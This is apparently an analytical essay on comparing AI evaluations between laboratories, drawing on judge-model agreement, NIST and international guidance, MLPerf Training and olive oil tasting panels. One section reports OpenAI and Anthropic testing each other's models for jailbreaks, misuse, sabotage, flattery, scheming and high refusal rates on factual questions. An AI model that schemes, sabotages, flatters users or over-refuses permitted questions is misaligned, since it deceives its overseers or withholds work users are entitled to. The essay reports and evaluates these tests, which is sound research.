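As with ensembles of reward models, averaging can't remove the errors that the judges share. On acceptable language, the average of even an unlimited number of judges would correlate with the shared human view at no more than about 0.58. By the same reasoning, the correlation is 0.60 for one person and 0.79 for the average of three people.

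Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that, for both subjective qualities, no number of these judges would match even one person. This seems too strong for hallucinations. They extrapolated from groups of up to five judges by assuming that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, but with ordinary averaging it shrinks more slowly. The usual formula for averages fits their results closely and predicts that about ten similar judges would match one person. But the ceiling of 0.67 would remain, so a small panel of people would still do better.

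Choosing judges from different developers may not help. On the study's other dataset, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different developers. Fine-tuning three models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but hardly brought their rankings closer to people's.

That dataset also has the results closest to preference fine-tuning, because judges picked the better of two health answers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.445 between two judges and 0.128 between judges and people. However, the data pool ratings from 15 annotators without recording who gave each one, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with each other. If they disagreed a lot, even an ideal judge would have scored poorly. The study doesn't establish why the judges agree with each other, though overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning are plausible causes. The gap varied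 greatly between languages and nearly vanished in Telugu.

These results mean that when two laboratories share a judge, close agreement on a win rate is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. Using two different judges is a better check, but the laboratories also need human ratings of a sample of the same answers.

### Common guidance and a blind test

By early 2026 the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on, including that others should be able to repeat an evaluation and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty. The members had not settled how much information to share. Publishing the test questions lets another laboratory repeat the test, but it also lets developers train their models on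 the questions.

In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting. The guidance would have helped with several of the problems in the 2024 pilot. It tells evaluators to use the same criteria and graders for every model they compare, but lets prompts differ if the aim is to find the best a model can do. It also tells them to keep complete logs, check judge models against human ratings, and compare early results with published scores in case the host is running a degraded copy of the model, such as one with its weights rounded too coarsely.

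Evaluators who improve their prompts should do so on separate questions, reserving perhaps 20–30% of the benchmark for the final test. This prevents them from tailoring the prompt to the final test questions, but it makes the score less precise. On GSM8K it would leave roughly 260 to 400 problems for the final test, and the standard error for a score of 95% would roughly double, from 0.6 points to between 1.1 and 1.3.

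The guidance mostly covers capability, meaning what a model can do. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave, and tests of refusals. These are the tests most needed for preference fine-tuning, and some of the advice would even harm them. For example, the guidance allows evaluators to look for the limit of a model's ability by changing the prompt until the model refuses less often. In a test of refusals, this would change the quantity being measured. There is no best prompt for measuring a tendency, so laboratories would have to agree on a representative set of prompts and keep to it.

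The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for choosing an automated benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network's document still cited that draft in July.

NIST has also started its own testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations will supply test data that the public can't see, so developers can't train on it. Developers will submit models, and NIST will run all the tests with the same metrics and scoring, so differences between testing laboratories can't distort the comparison between models. NIST will publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

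The programme is no substitute for a ring trial, because NIST alone runs the tests. It is also at an early stage, having launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. In its *FAQs*, NIST lists the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and warns that results on these tasks may not carry over to others.

In August, NIST released another draft with a different aim. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on standard ones. A hospital may well learn more from a test built around its own patients, but if every hospital builds its own test, the scores won't be comparable.

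### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic describes the assessments as simultaneous, and both companies published their results in August. This was a rare case of rival developers testing the behaviour of each other's models as well as their ability.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, but said it was not aiming for an exact comparison. It knew its own models better and accessed Anthropic's through a public interface. Both companies had relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests.

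Some of OpenAI's tests were built in a way that made them harder for its own models. One tested whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them. For this test, people had searched for conversations in which particular OpenAI models failed, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the exercise, but nobody had searched for their weak points in the same way. If Anthropic had built a test against Claude, o3 might have done better.

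Grading also affected the comparison. In one jailbreak test, Claude performed about as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automated grader. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and the smaller o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. Which company's models did better depends on how heavily the designer of the score chooses to penalize refusals relative to wrong answers.

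Anthropic's tests included misuse, sabotage and flattery of the user. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in them, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. In OpenAI's own tests for scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own aims), o3 was also among the best and o4-mini among the weakest. Because the two laboratories used different methods, their similar findings on o3 are stronger evidence together than either result alone.

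The two companies did not measure the same quantity, so nobody can calculate how far apart their scores would be for one model on one test. Finding out would require each company to run both sets of tests on both sets of models, with its own software and grader. OpenAI found the existing tests straightforward to run and thought more standard software would make the next round easier.

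## Reference materials, and tasting panels in which people are the instrument

OpenAI and Anthropic could not separate differences between their models from differences between their tests. Chemists with the same problem can measure a reference material, which is a stable, uniform item with a known property value. If a laboratory gets 5.6 for a sample known to contain 5.0, its method measures too high, whatever other laboratories find.

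How to make a reference material is less obvious for qualities that only people can judge, such as tone or helpfulness. Olive oil grading is a useful precedent. Trained tasters decide whether a producer may legally sell an oil as extra virgin, and they check their scores against oils with assigned values.

### Making a reference material

A producer of reference materials usually starts with one large batch of a substance such as blood serum, mixes it thoroughly and divides it among hundreds of bottles. The bottles must be uniform, so the producer measures a selection of them several times each. If the bottles differ from one another by more than repeat measurements of a single bottle do, the producer adds the excess to the uncertainty of the final value. To check that the contents are also stable, the producer stores bottles at several temperatures and measures them over months to find out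 how long they keep and whether they survive shipping.

To set the value, the producer uses a very accurate method or combines results from several expert laboratories. The stated uncertainty has to cover all of these steps:

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{char}}^2 + u_{\text{hom}}^2 + u_{\text{stab}}^2}$$

Here $u_{\text{char}}$ is the uncertainty of the measurements that set the value, $u_{\text{hom}}$ comes from differences between bottles and $u_{\text{stab}}$ from possible changes over time. If these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 0.41. Certificates commonly state twice the total, which gives an interval with about 95% coverage, so this one might list the value as 5.0 ± 0.8.

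The value also needs traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons that connects it to an agreed reference, with a stated uncertainty at each link. A shop's scales, for example, are connected to the definition of the kilogram through a series of increasingly accurate weights. *Performance testing of new artificial olfactory reference materials in virgin olive oil* (Barbieri, Aparicio-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) summarises ISO's distinction between two classes of material. A certified reference material comes with a certificate that documents its traceability and uncertainty. An ordinary reference material only has to be uniform, stable and well enough characterised for its intended use.

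Laboratories use reference materials to calibrate instruments or to check them for bias. They should not use the same material for both, because an instrument calibrated on a sample will measure that sample correctly.

As a reference material, a saved checkpoint is more uniform and stable than any serum, since every copy is identical and the file does not age. Assigning it a reference value is harder because a win rate is defined by the test used to measure it, so the chain of comparisons behind that value can only end in an agreed procedure.

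### A serum that made tests disagree

A reference material must be commutable, meaning that different methods respond to it as they respond to real samples. Otherwise, even a uniform, stable material with a careful certificate can give misleading results.

A European reference serum from the early 1990s, ERM-DA470, shows why. Its producers wanted laboratories' protein measurements to agree. But for ceruloplasmin, a copper-carrying protein that doctors measure when they suspect Wilson's disease, the serum did not behave like patients' serum in some commercial tests. Tests calibrated against it gave different results for the same patients, even though their manufacturers could all claim traceability to it.

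For example, suppose the reference serum contains 0.20 grams per litre, but one test picks up only 80% as much signal from it as from a patient's serum with the same content. Calibration sets that weaker signal to mean 0.20, so the test reads every patient 25% too high. A patient with 0.17, below a common cut-off of 0.20 for suspecting the disease, gets a result of 0.21, which is above it. The test still reads the reference serum correctly, so measuring that serum again would not reveal the error. To find it, somebody has to run the reference serum and many patients' samples through several tests and check whether the serum fits the same pattern as the patients' samples.

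Reference answers for judge models could fail in the same way. Suppose several laboratories check their judges against a set of short answers from an old model, which people have rated carefully. A judge that favours long answers may agree with people on this set, which contains none, but overrate a newly trained policy that writes at length. Reward models with equal accuracy on held-out pairs have already shown this weakness when scoring policies' new answers. The reference answers would need to resemble those that laboratories currently grade, and somebody would have to keep replacing them.

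### Choosing and training olive oil tasters

The International Olive Council (IOC), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for olive oil, adopted its tasting method in 1987. Experts from six countries developed the method from 1982 to 1986, and it entered legislation in 1991, according to the IOC's *The Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2020). The European Court of Auditors reports in *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026) that olive oil is the only food for which EU law explicitly requires an organoleptic (sensory) assessment.

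A panel has 8 to 12 tasters. The International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) recommends starting with two or three times as many candidates as the panel needs. The panel leader interviews them and turns away people who show little interest, have no time or can't express themselves clearly.

The leader then finds the faintest smell the group can detect. Starting with an oil that has a strong defect, such as rancidity, the leader repeatedly halves its concentration in a neutral oil. Candidates smell each dilution next to a blank and report whether the two differ. One pair is two blanks, which exposes candidates who report differences that aren't there. The group's threshold is the concentration at which 75% of the answers are correct. The guide calls this threshold "not linked to any habit or preference", so panels in different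 countries can use it as a common starting point.

A harder test uses 12 glasses with the same defect, lined up in order of strength. For most defects, each glass is 1.5 times as strong as the next. The candidate learns the series by smell, then leaves the room while the leader removes one glass and closes the gap. The candidate returns and tries to put the glass back where it belongs. Each candidate does this with four glasses for each of four attributes. The leader rejects anyone who misplaces a glass by more than three positions, or whose squared errors add up to more than 34. Over 16 placements, the limit of 34 allows a typical error of about one and a half positions.

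The guide recommends about 40 hours of training. Tasters score oils on their own, compare their scores with assigned values and discuss the difficulties with the leader. They also learn to use the scale, a 10-centimetre line, in the same way. For example, a taster who has to bring their nose right up to the glass to notice a defect should mark it at 3.5 or lower. Preference annotators seldom get such a concrete rule for telling a 3 from a 5.

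### From eight scores to a legal grade

The tasters sit in separate booths and taste glasses of oil warmed to about 28 °C. Each taster marks the strength of every defect and of positive attributes such as fruitiness. The panel's score for an attribute is the median of its tasters' marks. In the EU, an extra virgin oil must have some fruitiness and a median of zero for defects. A virgin oil must also have some fruitiness, but its strongest defect may score up to 3.5. Any other oil is lampante, which needs refining before people can eat it. The IOC's standard has an extra grade, "ordinary", between virgin and lampante.

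Here is an invented panel of eight that has found an oil to be rancid:

| Case | Scores for rancidity | Median | EU grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7, 3.8, 4.0 | 3.45 | Virgin |
| One taster gives 9.0 instead of 4.0 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7, 3.8, 9.0 | 3.45 | Virgin |
| One taster gives 3.8 instead of 3.4 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 3.8, 3.8, 4.0 | 3.60 | Lampante |

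The taster's wild score of 9.0 does not distort the median. But when an oil is close to a limit, a small change in a score near the middle can alter its grade. Averaging would not fix this, because any sharp limit turns small differences in scores into large differences in price.

The method also limits how far the tasters may disagree. Their robust coefficient of variation, a measure of spread relative to the median that is insensitive to outliers, must not exceed 20%. Spain's agriculture ministry, the Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación (2016), tells panel leaders to aim for similar scores but never identical ones, because people naturally differ in sensitivity.

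### Ring tests and monthly reference oils

*Inter-laboratory validation of newly formulated reference materials for olive oil sensory analysis* (Bendini, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a panel has to do well in two proficiency tests a year to gain IOC recognition. The assigned value of each oil is the median of all the panels' medians. The z-scores use a standard deviation of 0.7, based on past results, so a panel can be 1.4 points away from the assigned value and still pass. The chemists' society AOCS runs a separate scheme that uses the same tasting method and sends out four oils each quarter.

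The IOC's z-score uses the strength of the main defect each panel finds in an oil, regardless of which defect it is. A panel that finds an oil rancid at 3.0 therefore gets the same score as one that finds it musty at 3.0. This gap would matter for language models too, because two models with the same refusal rate can refuse different requests.

Panels also check themselves between ring tests. The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (June 2026) call for panels to use at least one reference material a month, except in months when they have no samples to analyse. The Council's *Directrices de control de calidad interno para laboratorios sensoriales* (2025) already contained this rule. Under the 2026 guidelines, not every procedure is compulsory, and panel leaders may choose the most suitable ones.

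For its monthly check, the panel should use a certified material if one exists, and otherwise oil left over from a proficiency test, whose assigned value comes from the panels that took part. If neither is available, the laboratory prepares its own oil and characterises it by comparing results with at least three accredited panels. The value is therefore traceable only to the judgement of other tasters. A supply is hard to maintain because oils change in storage and each tasting uses a lot of oil, but laboratories can keep control samples in the refrigerator for a year.

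Panels also taste some oils twice without knowing it, and about 9% of samples should serve as such checks. The guidelines use two measures for each taster:

$$PN = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{i,1}-x_{i,2})^2 \qquad\qquad DN = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{i}-m_i)^2$$

The precision number $PN$ compares a taster's first score for oil $i$, $x_{i,1}$, with the same taster's second score, $x_{i,2}$. The deviation number $DN$ compares the taster's score, $x_i$, with $m_i$, either the panel's median or the oil's assigned value. The number of oils, $n$, is usually 6 to 10. Both $PN$ and $DN$ should be 2.0 or lower, which allows a typical difference of about 1.4 points. A taster who exceeds the limit gets more training and stays off the panel until their results recover.

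Even with assigned values, someone has to decide how far a taster's scores may differ from them. In one of the guidelines' examples, a taster scores three oils at 3.9, 2.0 and 8.0, against assigned values of 4.3, 1.0 and 6.1. The taster passes if the limit is two standard deviations of the laboratories' results, but fails if it is the narrower confidence interval around each assigned value. The panel leader may choose either criterion, so two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same taster.

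### Six panels and 334 oils

*Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels* (Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this system works. Six panels, from Germany, Croatia, France, Italy, Slovenia and Turkey, tasted 334 commercial oils from two harvests. An oil counted as classified if at least four panels agreed on both its grade and its main defect, if it had one.

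The panels reached this standard for 289 oils on the first attempt. They then tasted the other 45 again, after receiving IOC reference materials and oils that at least three accredited panels had characterised. The panel leaders did not know what kind of disagreement had occurred, and the tasters did not discuss the oils openly. This time the panels agreed on 41. The researchers excluded one oil because it smelled of lemon, which left 329 of the 334 oils classified, or 98.5%.

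The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the reference oils helped. Agreement among four of six panels is a modest standard. If six panels chose between two grades by tossing coins, at least four would agree 69% of the time. The panels also had to agree on the main defect, which is harder, but some of the 45 oils would probably have met the standard on a second tasting anyway. Retasting half of them without reference oils would have shown how many.

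In the second year, the researchers sent three of the oils twice under different codes. Each oil got the same grade both times, but the agreed main defect changed for two of them. One was "fusty" under one code and "rancid" under the other, and the second changed from "brine" to "winey". Barbieri and colleagues suggest that these oils had several defects of similar strength. Panels that agreed on how to describe an oil once did not always describe it the same way the next time.

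Official recognition did not guarantee close agreement either. All six panels had some form of public recognition, yet for one batch of oils, one panel's scores for the main defect were satisfactory in only 25 of 48 cases, because that panel tended to use higher numbers than the others. Another panel had 18 satisfactory scores out of 19 in a later batch. The share of oils that needed a second tasting fell from 16% in the first year to 11% in the second. Regular feedback may have helped, but the oils were also different, so the improvement could have other causes.

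### Reference oils made from a formula

Natural reference oils run out, and next year's rancid oil will not smell quite like this year's. Researchers have therefore tried to reproduce the defects by adding chemicals to refined oil, for example acetic acid and ethanol for the winey-vinegary defect and hexanal for rancidity. Anyone with the formula could in principle make the same material. Tasters smell these oils but do not taste them.

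Bendini and colleagues sent two such materials to 12 panels in Europe and the United States, with 106 tasters in total. Of these tasters, 83 considered the winey-vinegary material useful and 93 considered the rancid one useful. The panels agreed well on how strong the smells were, and 10 of the 12 had satisfactory z-scores for each material.

However, the values were far from those that six panels had given the same dilutions in earlier work:

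| Material | Earlier value, six panels | New value, 12 panels | Robust standard deviation between the 12 panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winey-vinegary | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Rancid | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

On the IOC's scale, the earlier value for the rancid material would have a z-score of −4 against the new one, and anything beyond ±3 is unsatisfactory. For a real oil, the change from 3.0 to 5.8 would lower the grade from virgin to lampante. Bendini and colleagues suspect that the refined oil itself turned rancid in storage and transit. If so, the panels were right both times and the material had changed. Because the panels agreed closely in the second trial, the change could be detected only by comparison with the earlier result. The formula may be reproducible, but a laboratory could not yet rely on its assigned value.

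The trial also does not settle whether the materials are commutable. Tasters gave their opinion on whether each material was useful for recognising the natural defect. A stronger test would check whether panels that score the formulated rancid oil too high also score naturally rancid oils too high.

### What disagreement costs in Spain

Panels still disagree often enough to cause disputes. In the same trial, the 12 panels graded eight coded samples of real oil with mild defects. For each sample, 8 to 10 panels chose virgin and the rest chose another grade, usually extra virgin.

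The Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain* reports an estimate by the consultancy Vilcon that such disagreement cost Spanish growers €1.148 billion over ten years, because panels downgraded oils that were really extra virgin. Vilcon had a notary prepare 36 coded samples and sent them to 28 IOC-approved laboratories. Of the 33 samples with official extra virgin status, 7 came back as virgin. From this, Vilcon estimated that about 170,000 tonnes a year may end up in the wrong grade, and it used average prices to calculate the loss.

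The estimate is rough. Even if the 33 oils were a random sample of Spanish production, the 95% interval for the share downgraded would run from about 11% to 38%, so the loss could be roughly half or double the published figure. The official grades also depend on tasting, so a downgrade shows that assessments differ but not which is right. Because nearly all the samples were extra virgin, the test could hardly detect the opposite mistake, in which a panel passes a virgin oil as extra virgin and the grower gains. Buyers also gain much of what growers lose, because they get a better oil for less money.

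Like Vilcon, PricewaterhouseCoopers complained about tasting panels. In an earlier study for Spanish bottlers and exporters, it reported 30% variability between panels in extra virgin classifications and called tasting an inappropriate quality control. The bottlers and exporters, who paid for the study, had a commercial interest in its findings.

The report in Olive Oil Times includes no reply to Vilcon from the IOC or the panels, but defenders of tasting had answered earlier attacks. Supporters of a manifesto quoted by Olive Oil Times called the method indispensable because it tells grades apart better than chemical analysis. Vossen (2011), in *Olive Oil Taste Panels Are Not The Problem*, suggested that some producers simply wanted to sell lower-grade oil at a higher price, and challenged critics to put an official panel to a scientific test. Vilcon's coded samples are a step toward such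 a test. Vilcon wants instruments to support the panels, not replace them, and the Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación (2024) has joined an agreement to develop such technology.

According to the European Court of Auditors, 93% of chemical analyses in official checks across the EU found that olive oils met the requirements, compared with 68% of tasting assessments. The gap could mean that tasters catch defects that chemistry misses or that they reject good oils, and the checks can't settle which. The authorities also pick riskier oils to check, so the figures don't describe the whole market. When the auditors bought 28 oils in shops without targeting risky ones, only two failed, and both had a chemical result out of range. An operator who disagrees with a panel can ask for assessments by two other panels.

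### Tasters and annotators

Annotators for preference fine-tuning resemble tasters in that people are the measuring instrument, their scores vary, and laboratories have to combine those scores. But a taster has to detect a defined defect and rate its strength, leaving personal liking aside. Bitterness counts as a positive attribute of olive oil, so a taster who hates it must still record it as one. An annotator often has to say which of two answers is better, and the laboratory may want to know which one the annotator likes.

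Of the two measures of a taster's performance, precision, which measures how consistent people are with themselves, would be useful for almost any annotator. Deviation, which measures how far a person is from the group, is harder to apply to annotators. A high deviation is a fault in a taster, but an annotator may have one simply because they belong to a minority.

| Practice from olive oil | Annotators looking for a defined fault | Annotators stating their own preference |
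|---|---|---|
| Select people by a sensitivity test | Useful, because some people miss the fault | Risky, because it changes whose preferences count |
| Hide repeated items | Useful | Useful |
| Retrain people who differ from an assigned value | Useful, if experts set the value | Replaces their preference with somebody else's |
| Report only the median | Reasonable | Hides a divided population |

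A laboratory could therefore run something like an olive oil panel to check answers for faults such as invented references or wrong doses of medicine. The panel would need a written definition of each fault, a set of answers with values assigned by several expert groups, and regular hidden checks. Laboratories could exchange these answers in ring trials, and disagreement would usually mean that someone needed training or that a definition was unclear.

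The same programme would be a mistake for questions such as whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving user or offer practical advice. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer comfort. A laboratory could assign comfort as the reference value and train the other 45 until they agreed. Its precision and deviation numbers would then look excellent, and a second laboratory with the same training materials would reproduce them, but neither would still be measuring what those 45 wanted.

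Olive oil tasting still involves value judgements. Somebody had to decide that mustiness is a defect and bitterness a merit, and the tasters have no say in it. Agreement between panels shows that they apply these definitions consistently, but does not show that shoppers prefer higher-graded oil.

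## MLPerf Training: a working scheme for comparing training runs between companies

Companies that make or rent out AI hardware already compare training runs in a contest called MLPerf Training, whereas olive oil panels compare finished products. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs the contest and publishes results about every six months. Twenty organisations entered the v5.1 round, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), and the v6.0 results followed in June 2026.

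In MLPerf, every entrant trains a model to the same fixed quality, and the score is the time this takes. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* why measuring processing speed alone would not be enough. Some shortcuts, such as rounding numbers more coarsely, speed up each step but make the model worse, and the damage may appear only late in training.

### What entrants may change

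For each task, MLCommons publishes a reference implementation, a program that defines the model, the data processing and the training procedure. Entrants usually rewrite it for their own hardware. In the closed division, intended for like-for-like comparisons, the rewritten program must be mathematically equivalent to the reference, including how it sets the initial weights and orders the data. The open division allows other models and training methods.

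Equivalence is hard to achieve because libraries implement standard algorithms differently. Mattson and colleagues give the example of momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. If $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\alpha$ the share carried over and $w$ a weight, two libraries calculate:

$$\text{Caffe: } m \leftarrow \alpha m + \eta g,\;\; w \leftarrow w - m \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } m \leftarrow \alpha m + g,\;\; w \leftarrow w - \eta m$$

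The results are the same as long as the learning rate stays constant. If it drops to a tenth, PyTorch's steps shrink immediately, while Caffe's next step still contains momentum built up at the old rate.

Entrants may adjust only listed settings. For pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, AMD names these as the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples. The batch size has to be adjustable because a system with a thousand processors can't work efficiently on batches meant for eight. During the review period, a company may also copy a rival's settings and rerun its entry with no other changes. This "borrowing" improved several entries in the first two rounds, and the borrowed settings often worked on different processors and software, usually at a similar scale. That is encouraging for laboratories that want to share a training recipe.

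A strict automatic checker reads the logged settings. In *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, Hong reported that an entry from the University of Florida failed because it set the learning rate to decay over 1,362,287 steps instead of 1,362,286.

### Repeated runs and review by rivals

Every MLPerf entry requires several runs. Most tasks require ten, according to MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who build reference implementations. Pretraining the largest Llama 3.1 model requires only three because each run is expensive. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists 40 runs in the v3.0 round for a medical imaging task with a small dataset and erratic results. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest.

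Under MLPerf's 2024 submission rules, every entrant then reviews at least one other entry. Objectors have to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If discussion fails, the entrants vote, including on objections to their own entries. The rules call this a "balance of interests", since all the other voters are competitors too. A random number generator breaks ties as a last resort.

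The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, provided the company fixes it in later rounds. The committee's deliberations stay confidential, but MLCommons publishes the code and logs with the results.

### Reference convergence points

The time a run takes is the number of training samples it needs divided by the number it processes per second. Better hardware and software raise the second number. If an entry needs far fewer samples than the reference, however, it may not be following the same training procedure. MLCommons checks for this with reference convergence points, which its guide explains how to produce:

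1. The people building the task run the reference many times and plot quality against the amount of training. They set the target just after the curve bends and starts to level off. Before the bend, quality is too noisy. Much later, the curve is so flat that a tiny difference in quality greatly changes the finishing point.
2. They choose $N$, the number of runs that each entrant must submit, based on the spread and cost of the runs.
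3. They run the reference with at least $2N$ seeds at each of three or more batch sizes, and record how many samples each run needs to reach the target.
4. For each batch size, the checking software calculates the mean, the standard deviation and the lowest average that it will accept from an entrant.

*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a bug report from the v5.1 round by the GitHub user psyhtest, gives the results of 20 reference runs with a batch size of 32. Three runs reached the target after 196,608 samples, eight after 208,896, five after 221,184 and four after 233,472. The values are evenly spaced because the program tests the model only at regular intervals. The mean is 215,040 samples and the standard deviation is 11,977.

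The checker's minimum matches a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. Dropping the two extreme runs from each side leaves 18 reference runs and 8 from an entrant with ten runs, which gives

$$215{,}040 - 1.711 \times 11{,}977 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18}+\tfrac{1}{8}} = 206{,}333$$

Here 1.711 is the critical value of the t-distribution for 24 degrees of freedom. An entry whose training matched the reference exactly would fall below this minimum about one time in 20. The entry in the report averaged 180,576 samples, 16% below the reference mean, so it failed.

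According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf normalises results that converge faster than the reference with the same settings. This removes the small advantage an entry can have even after passing the check. Suppose an entry averages 210,000 samples in 100 minutes, while the reference needs 215,040. At the same processing speed, the entry would have taken 102.4 minutes to process that many samples, so that becomes its time.

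The original reference runs may have used poor settings, in which case the failed entry was not at fault. One proposed fix was to slow the entry down with a longer warm-up and a different learning rate, and the other was for NVIDIA to submit new reference runs. MLCommons' table for the same round gives reference means of 161,587 samples at a batch size of 16 and 226,714 at 64, with no entry for 32. Linear interpolation gives about 183,000 at 32, which is close to what the failed entry needed. Because a reference shows only what one team's program does, another team's results can differ from it because that team did the job better.

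### The closest task to preference fine-tuning

MLPerf has no preference fine-tuning task. MLCommons' *Introduction to MLPerf Training* reports that a task force considered RLHF in 2023 but chose LoRA because it is simpler and needs less computation. Entrants train Llama 2 70B to summarise US government reports. They adjust about 55 million added weights, equal to 0.08% of the model, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 2 70B LoRA*.

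Training stops when the cross-entropy loss on held-out summaries falls to 0.925. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 40%. Each entry needs ten runs, which can be very short. NVIDIA (2026) reports a time of 0.4 minutes on 512 processors in the v6.0 round.

The loss is a stand-in for the quality of the summaries, which is usually measured with ROUGE, a count of the words or phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE takes much longer to calculate, and the task force found a correlation of 0.9 between it and the loss. Even entrants can confuse the two. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives the target loss of 0.925 as a ROUGE-2 score, which would require a summary to share nearly all its word pairs with the human one. The error does no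 harm here because every company's software has to test the same loss, but it would in a trial where laboratories wrote their own tests from a description.

MLCommons' reference runs for this task in v5.1 show how much chance affects the amount of training needed:

| Batch size | Mean samples to reach the target | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,187 | 308 | 10% |
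| 16 | 4,051 | 422 | 10% |
| 128 | 11,290 | 867 | 8% |

Training with larger batches takes more samples in total, so an entry has to be compared with reference runs at a suitable batch size. The spread is wider than in the Llama 3.1 8B example, where it was under 6% of the mean. With 20 reference runs and the same test, an entrant at a batch size of 8 could average about 7% fewer samples than the reference and still pass.

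### The variance that remains

In MLPerf, chance affects the time a run takes to reach a fixed score, whereas in most preference fine-tuning experiments the amount of training is fixed and chance affects the final score. Averaging runs reduces the variation in time, and MLCommons puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging tasks and ±5% for the others. The ±5% figure is plausible for the fine-tuning task, since averaging ten runs with a spread of 10% leaves a standard deviation of about 3%.

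Small gaps between companies' results therefore mean little. Red Hat reported that its fine-tuning entry in the v4.0 round was within 3.5% to 8.6% of other entries on similar hardware. If each result is uncertain by 5%, the difference between two is uncertain by about 7%, so noise could explain much of that range.

Companies in MLPerf deliberately use different hardware, so it is not a ring trial. But the public logs record how many samples each run needed, which doesn't depend directly on processing speed. A researcher could estimate a between-laboratory variance for fine-tuning, without training any models, by comparing these numbers between companies that used the same batch size and settings. The estimate would probably be too low, because the checker removes entries that converge unusually fast.

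### What would work for preference fine-tuning

Reference runs would be the most useful part of MLPerf to copy. Before asking others to match a preference recipe, its developers could run it 20 times and publish the results with their spread. Another laboratory could then tell whether its own result was unusual, instead of comparing it with a single published score. Choosing the number of runs from measured variance would also work, as would publishing machine-readable logs. A program could check those logs for the kinds of implementation details that people have discovered by rebuilding pipelines.

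MLPerf's test for unusual results flags only entries that learn too fast, since a slow entry already gets a worse time. In a comparison of alignment outcomes, the test would have to cover both directions, because a refusal rate could be suspiciously high or low.

Dropping the best and worst runs would be a mistake because it could hide collapses that users of the recipe would want to know about. If one run in ten collapses on average, an entry of ten runs has a 74% chance of containing at most one collapse, and dropping the worst run would remove it. MLCommons avoids this problem by choosing tasks on which every trial seed reaches the target, a requirement some PPO recipes would not meet.

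The quality target is the hardest part of MLPerf to transfer to preference fine-tuning. Anyone can calculate the loss on a fixed set of summaries, and MLCommons requires the data and starting checkpoints to remain available until a year after a task's last use. A win rate in preference fine-tuning depends on a judge, which may be a commercial model that its developer later withdraws. MLPerf once used a win rate as a target, for a reinforcement learning task in which a program had to win 50% of its games of Go against a saved checkpoint. But Go has rules that determine the winner, and there are no such rules for deciding whether a grieving user needed comfort or advice.

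Two entries can also reach the same target with models that behave differently. MLPerf doesn't need to check for this, and it requires training entries to include code and logs but not the trained model. A scheme for preference fine-tuning would need the models as well, because the laboratories disagree about how they behave.

### Companies that want to win

MLPerf entrants use their results in advertising, which affects what they submit. They choose which tasks to enter, and NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* notes that only NVIDIA's platform had entries in all seven v6.0 tasks. Entrants skip optional measurements most often. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reported that only Lenovo measured power consumption in the v5.0 round, so nobody could compare it between companies.

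Entrants can also withdraw their results after seeing how everyone did. In the sample schedule in MLPerf's rules, they receive a summary of all results half an hour after the submission deadline and have nearly three more weeks to remove their own. Proficiency tests forbid this because it lets poor results disappear. A chip maker's missing result may only mean that its product was slow, but if AI developers could withdraw from a comparison of harmful answers, the models with the worst results might be missing from the table.

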